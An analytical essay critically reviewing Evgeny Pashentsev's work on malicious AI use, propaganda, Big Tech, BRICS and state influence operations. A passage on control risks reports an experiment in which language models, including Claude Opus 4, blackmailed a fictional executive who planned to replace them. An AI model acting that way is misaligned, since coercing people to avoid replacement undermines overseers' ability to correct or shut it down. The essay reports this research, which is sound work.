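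Pashentsev pays more attention to the large American technology companies than to any other antisocial force today. In 2024 he argued that the war in Ukraine had destroyed their claim to neutrality and made them harder to criticise, because governments now needed them for national security. He cites Microsoft's help in moving Ukrainian government data to servers across Europe, and a statement by the head of the US National Security Agency that America had carried out information operations in support of Ukraine. He concludes that the industry now serves psychological warfare. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since moving data to safer servers is not psychological warfare, and the statement about American operations did not describe what the companies had done.

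He sees this trend ending in the "techno-fascism" he warned of in 2021. Automation would end a narrow elite's need for most workers, and perfected manipulation would keep those workers from resisting. The elite could then get rid of the population almost without conflict. He gives no date or probability for this, and it would require manipulation far more effective than any he believed had been achieved. The scenario explains why he links propaganda so closely to the ownership of AI, since an elite that still needed workers or faced their resistance would have a reason to compromise.

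His later writing complicates the claim that the danger lies in people. In his RIAC article on the BRICS report, Pashentsev distinguishes general AI, which could do any human task, from "strong AI", which would have something like consciousness, desires and a will. He says people will be behind all malicious use until strong AI exists, after which AI might have malicious intentions of its own. He also imagines an AI that produces scientific knowledge faster than any human, and warns that some of this knowledge could destroy society "even without the participation of malicious actors". This danger comes from technical progress itself and doesn't clearly fit any of his three levels.

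### Why he calls separate measures a palliative

Pashentsev argues that if the underlying problem is a sick society, treating the symptoms will not cure it. He calls unconnected legal, political and technical measures a palliative that at best gains time and at worst hides that things are getting worse. He thinks it is hardly possible to restrain antisocial actors' use of AI while leaving their economic and political power intact.

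American elections are his clearest example. By late March 2024, bans on election deepfakes had been proposed in 41 states, and 11 had passed laws. Pashentsev finds it revealing that politicians want to remove deepfakes while the law still lets candidates lie. He adds that a system for detecting fakes won't help if people distrust the government or corporation that provides it. This is a good objection to relying on detection alone, but a weaker one to laws that punish the makers of fakes, because such laws can deter some of them even if the public distrusts the government.

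He does not reject such measures altogether, but wants them to form part of a "socially oriented transformation of society". He says this should not copy past models, but gives few details of what it would involve. He thinks the big digital platforms need stronger international control, but that only united and socially minded actors could provide it, and that today's states, corporations and parties only partly fit that description. This leaves it unclear who would carry out the transformation.

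He is more definite about education. He wants schools to produce responsible citizens who use AI to develop their own abilities, because passive consumers are easier to manipulate. For the same reason, he opposes a universal basic income as the answer to automation. He argues that a population living in idleness would decay, as Rome did on bread and circuses. He cites a study of 285 students in Pakistan and China that attributed 68.9% of "laziness" to AI, but a survey of this kind can show only a correlation between answers, not that AI made anyone lazy. He also admits that education has limits, since people who speak up in an unhealthy society may risk their lives.

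Pashentsev also sees AI as part of the remedy. Besides defensive software like the tool he helped to design in 2019, he supports "augmented intelligence", a partnership in which people stay at the centre and AI helps them to learn, check information and make decisions. He argues that people need this help because there is now more information than they can absorb unaided. In time, he expects people to be physically connected to AI through implants or other forms of "cyborgization". This may well help them to spot falsehoods, but it would also give whoever controls the AI a more direct way to influence them, which is the danger he warns about.

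By 2024 he had tied much of this programme to BRICS. He argued that its members need technological sovereignty, including their own chips and AI systems, because Western models learn mainly from English-language data and reproduce Western prejudices. He conceded that these countries also have acute internal conflicts, and that malicious actors could distort their AI systems too. His most practical proposal, made in 2020, is a network that would translate leading BRICS media and research journals into each reader's language. It could improve understanding between the countries, but it would also help their state media reach one another's citizens.

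The pursuit of sovereignty also conflicts with one of his earlier warnings. In 2021 he wrote that a country which left the global internet would protect its people from foreign psychological attacks but do enormous harm to free communication, and that a general break-up of the internet would be even worse. In the BRICS report, Pashentsev describes without objection a proposal by Dmitry Gusev, a member of the Russian parliament, for a separate BRICS internet service.

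## Where others disagree, and what the evidence says

### Is fear of AI a threat in itself?

Pashentsev puts deliberately spread horror stories about AI at the lowest of his three threat levels. In 2021 he wanted scientists to calm the public with "proactive explanatory work". By 2024 he attributed the fear to distrust of the authorities and companies that direct AI's development, not of AI itself.

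He supports this with polls. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Gallup found that only 8% of Americans had confidence in Congress. In a survey of 17 countries by the consultancy KPMG, most people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI, while in Finland only 16% did.

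None of these polls tested whether distrust of institutions causes distrust of AI, and Finland fits his theory poorly. Finns trust their government more than people in most rich countries do, so they should be relaxed about AI if he is right. The Pew survey also gives little support to his remedy. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 47% were mostly concerned and 15% mostly excited, and the gap had widened since the previous December. Hearing a lot about AI is not the same as understanding it, but more information does not clearly make people less worried.

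Pashentsev classes stories about lost jobs as a threat, but his own warnings are also alarming. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and he expects all uncreative work to disappear eventually. He also warns of "techno-fascism", which is more frightening than the stories about lost jobs.

He would answer that he blames the abusers, not the technology. This removes part of the tension, because someone who fears an oligarchy may want AI under public control, while someone who fears AI itself may want to stop it. But the distinction makes the classification depend on motive, which the audience usually can't see. A trade union and a company trying to hurt a competitor could circulate the same forecast of job losses, with the same effect on AI adoption.

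Pashentsev's focus on malicious use does not address the concern of researchers who think advanced AI could be dangerous even if nobody abuses it. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue their developers' goals. Pashentsev does take some of these scientists seriously. He describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 where Western and Chinese experts agreed on "red lines" for AI, and calls such contacts extremely important. Relying on a newspaper report, he mentions the red lines on bioweapons and cyberattacks. The scientists' statement also ruled out systems that copy themselves without human approval or seek undue power, neither of which requires a malicious user.

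Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had asked it to do anything harmful. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The experiment therefore shows that this behaviour is possible without a malicious user, but not how common it would be.

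Russian specialists disagree about this too. In December 2026, Lenta.ru reported that Alexander Kugaevskikh, a computer scientist at ITMO University in St Petersburg, saw no serious basis for leading developers' fears of losing control. He argued that people could still control neural networks' behaviour even if the networks' reasoning became too complex to follow. He is right that not understanding something doesn't in itself mean losing control of it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But when nobody understands a system, the only way to show control is to test its behaviour, and the models in the blackmail experiment failed such a test. Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads a data analysis and AI department at HSE University, told RT in October 2026 that the threats were real.

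Repeated tests in realistic conditions might settle this disagreement, if they showed either that capable systems accept correction when it conflicts with their task or that they often do not. More opinion polls will not settle it. For now, Pashentsev's 2021 description of the public's major concerns as "completely unfounded" is much too strong.

### The bubble warning

Exaggerated hopes belong to the same level of threat, and Pashentsev made a prediction about them that can be compared with events. In his introduction to the first survey's results, dated 29 November 2021, and the commentary that followed, he asked whether the growth of the big technology companies was inflating a huge financial bubble. The combined value of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had risen from $4.9 trillion at the end of 2019 to about $10 trillion. He feared a crash that would enrich a few people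 and ruin hundreds of millions or more. He also suggested that a war or a large military provocation might trigger the crash and provide a convenient culprit to blame.

His timing was good. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, had peaked ten days earlier, and it fell by about a third in 2022. The usual explanation for the fall is rising inflation and interest rates. But the ruin did not follow, and by the end of February 2024 the index had passed its old record. In October 2025 Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, became the first company worth $5 trillion. The Bank of England warned that month that AI companies' shares looked overvalued.

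So Pashentsev was right about a fall, but the catastrophe he warned of had not happened by the end of 2025. A later crash would do little to vindicate his 2021 warning, because anyone who predicts a crash without giving a date will probably be right eventually. It also would not show malice, since investors can overpay because they are too hopeful. To count inflated hopes as malicious use, he would need evidence that particular people spread claims they knew to be false.

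### How far can AI change minds?

Pashentsev had little direct evidence of AI's persuasive power when he first argued that AI might come to control public consciousness, but there is much more now.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. When the researchers combined the most persuasive training and instructions, the models moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. When the researchers followed up on some of the ordinary conversations a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

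These are large effects. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) found smaller ones for the choice between candidates in a real election, which is harder to influence. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, still more than political advertisements usually achieve. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by around ten points.

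The experiments support Pashentsev's April 2024 claim that AI could already influence public consciousness. His examples, such as fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest that drew nearly five million views, showed that fakes could spread widely but not that they changed anyone's opinion. He was also right to worry about half-truths. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive setting about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate.

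The way the models persuaded people fits Pashentsev's account less well. He and several members of his 2021 panel expected AI to find people's psychological weak points by studying their profiles. In the British experiments, adapting the message to the individual added less than one point on average. The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with what looked like facts. Lin and colleagues also found that a model forbidden to use facts became much less persuasive. Better personal data might produce stronger effects, but these experiments give no sign of a hidden weak point that makes a person easy to persuade.

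A 16-point shift also falls short of control. The participants had agreed to take part and heard only one side, in a conversation that lasted a few minutes. Voters who dislike politics may end the conversation, and a rival campaign can use the same tools. Neither study comes close to showing the reliable influence on which Pashentsev's argument depends.

A better test would follow people for months outside a paid survey while chatbots from competing campaigns argued with them, and would record how they voted. In their answers to Pashentsev, Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay suggested that people may stop trusting an election result just because they know someone is trying to manipulate the election. Their example was Donald Trump's false claims of fraud and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Persuasion experiments, including this one, cannot rule out such damage because it can occur even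 if AI persuades no one.

### Can rival states cooperate?

Most of the 2021 panel thought international cooperation against malicious AI use was important but difficult. Matthew Crosston called it "almost irrelevant", because the abuse happens far below the level where international law and sanctions operate. Marius Vacarelu expected cooperation only between countries that do not compete for the same territories, resources or positions. Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann thought ad hoc coalitions might do better than large organisations. Pavel Karasev, one of the Russian experts, also thought broad cooperation was unfeasible and preferred regional bodies such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization.

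Pashentsev replied that the difference between the pessimists and the rest was sometimes only one of degree, since the majority also saw serious obstacles. He thought that without cooperation, states could stop the abuse only by leaving the global internet, and he hoped the losses from doing so would deter them. To show that rivals could agree, he cited a joint Russian–American resolution on states' behaviour in cyberspace, which a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 3 November 2021.

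The resolution is a fair reply to Vacarelu, since Russia and the United States compete for nearly everything on his list. But it was easy for both governments to support, because it created no binding obligations and dealt with cybersecurity in general, where they could endorse work that UN groups had already finished.

It does not answer Crosston's objection, which concerns the people who carry out the abuse. Better evidence against that objection came in January 2022, when Russia's security service arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Ransomware is not psychological manipulation, but the arrests were at the level where Crosston thought cooperation could not work.

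Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. According to a Russian official, Washington closed the two countries' channel for cybersecurity talks that spring, and by autumn they were again backing rival UN resolutions.

Some cooperation continued. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a convention on cybercrime that began as a Russian proposal. Human rights organisations objected that governments could use the convention's powers to share evidence against their critics. Russia signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, but the United States did not. In July 2025 the UN's member states, including Russia and the United States, agreed to set up a permanent forum on cybersecurity.

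On this record, Vacarelu was too pessimistic about whether rivals can agree on texts, but he may yet be right that they can't agree to anything that requires them to give something up. Kuznetsov told RT that effective international control of AI would be extremely hard to establish. One reason, which Robert Borkowski gave in the 2021 survey, is that some states use AI maliciously themselves and so have no interest in stricter rules. A good test would be whether a government shuts down an influence operation run from its own territory after a rival supplies the evidence. Russia's arrest of the REvil suspects came closest, but a state can give up criminals who work for profit much more easily than people who work for it.

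### Who are the malicious actors?

Pashentsev mostly names Western companies and the governments that work with them as manipulators of opinion, though he knows that many governments do it. In 2021 he cited an estimate that organised manipulation on social media had spread from 28 countries in 2017 to 70 in 2019, with at least one political party or government agency in each using it on its own public. He accepts that technology companies elsewhere also raise serious questions, but says he concentrates on the American ones because their global role is greater.

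That is a reasonable basis for choosing among companies, and he has some evidence. He cites documents from a lawsuit showing that more than fifty Biden administration officials were involved in pressing technology companies to act against alleged misinformation. The US Supreme Court later rejected the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Officials did contact the companies, but whether this amounted to censorship remains in dispute.

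He is less critical of similar pressure in Russia. Pashentsev lists the fines and restrictions that various governments imposed on technology companies in 2021 and infers that the companies had disregarded the public interest. One of his examples is Russia's decision to slow down Twitter for giving access to banned information. That decision surely reflects what the Russian state wanted to hide as much as it reflects Twitter's conduct. He says only that it would be premature to judge whether the measures in different countries were balanced.

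Size is also no reason to pass over covert operations by states, and there are several well-documented Russian ones that used AI:

- In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X, many of which posed as Americans. According to court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of the AI software behind them, and an officer of Russia's security service was involved in running the network.
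- OpenAI reported in May 2024 that two Russian operations had used its models to write comments and articles. It also named operations from China, Iran and an Israeli company, and said that none of them had reached a large audience.
- Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. After it began using AI it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them no less persuasive.

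The first case is especially uncomfortable for Pashentsev because he and Bazarkina classified Google's decision to rank RT lower in its search results as malicious use of AI at the gravest level. By that standard, a network of accounts posing as Americans, whose software came from RT, must also count, and it fits their definition much better.

Some warnings about Russia are also unsound. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda about a third of the time. For *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots different questions and found such claims in only 5% of the answers. They thought the chatbots mostly repeated the claims where better sources were missing.

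Western governments have run such operations too. *Unheard Voice* (Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, 2022) described networks of fake accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Some of the accounts used AI-generated faces, and most of the posts got hardly any response. Meta later linked the accounts on its platforms to people associated with the US military. These findings support Pashentsev's suspicion of Western governments better than much of the evidence he offers.

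He could object that most of the evidence against Russia comes from American companies and officials, who may be quicker to look for Russian operations than American ones. That is a fair worry, though American researchers and companies also exposed the American network. The remedy is to judge every operation by the same criteria: who ran it, what the AI did, whether its main purpose was psychological damage, and how many people it reached. By those criteria, both the Russian and American state bodies in the cases above would belong on his list of antisocial actors.

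### His post and his article on Ukraine

Pashentsev's Foreign Ministry post may partly explain the imbalance. Russian scholars also have reasons for caution that are unrelated to their private opinions. Alexander Raikov wrote in the 2021 survey that Russians should not publicly discuss the most relevant malicious uses of AI against their country, because this would help its enemies. Since March 2022, Russians have also faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. Pashentsev's post is a reason to check which cases he leaves out, but it has no bearing on whether his complaints about Big Tech are right.

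Pashentsev's article on the war in Ukraine appeared on 9 March 2022, according to the entry in *Evgeny Pashentsev's Blog* (Pashentsev, 2022). Modern Diplomacy published it under the title "Forcing the Correct Choice". The subtitle is about deterring right-wing radicals and averting threats to Ukraine's nuclear sites, and it links those threats to the radicals. The article opens with Russia's stated aims to "demilitarize" and "denazify" the country, which it attributes to official statements.

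By the time the article appeared, the danger had instead come from the Russian army, which had occupied Chornobyl on the first day of the invasion and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant five days before publication. *Protecting Nuclear Facilities During War*, by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes how Russian forces fired explosive shells around Zaporizhzhia and abused staff at both sites. The plant lost its outside power supply and had to cool its reactors with emergency diesel generators. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, also reported that the Russian military attacked Ukrainian nuclear facilities in 2022, which experts had considered unlikely.

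This suggests that readers should be careful about accepting his view of who is to blame when Russia is a party to the conflict. It doesn't refute what he says about deepfakes or persuasion, which is a separate subject.

### A shortage of critics

Outside reviewers would normally catch such problems, but independent criticism of his work on AI is scarce. In January 2023 the Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia (2023) announced that RIAC had published a "review" of his second expert survey, but Pashentsev wrote that article himself. Kvarantan Soldatić's review is independent, but it covers the book on EU–Russia relations.

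Pashentsev thanks academics in Latvia, Japan and the United States, and two policy specialists in India, for help with editing the 2024 BRICS report. One of them, Greg Simons of Turiba University in Riga, edited the introduction. His editing was not an independent check, because the introduction also quotes him in support of the argument that BRICS can offer an alternative to the existing order.

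The best criticism of Pashentsev's framework may be in his own surveys, where, to his credit, he published Crosston's refusal to accept the opening question and Borkowski's remark about states. But these are only a few sentences in a questionnaire. A specialist could test the framework better by applying its three levels of threat to cases Pashentsev did not choose and reporting how often they fit.
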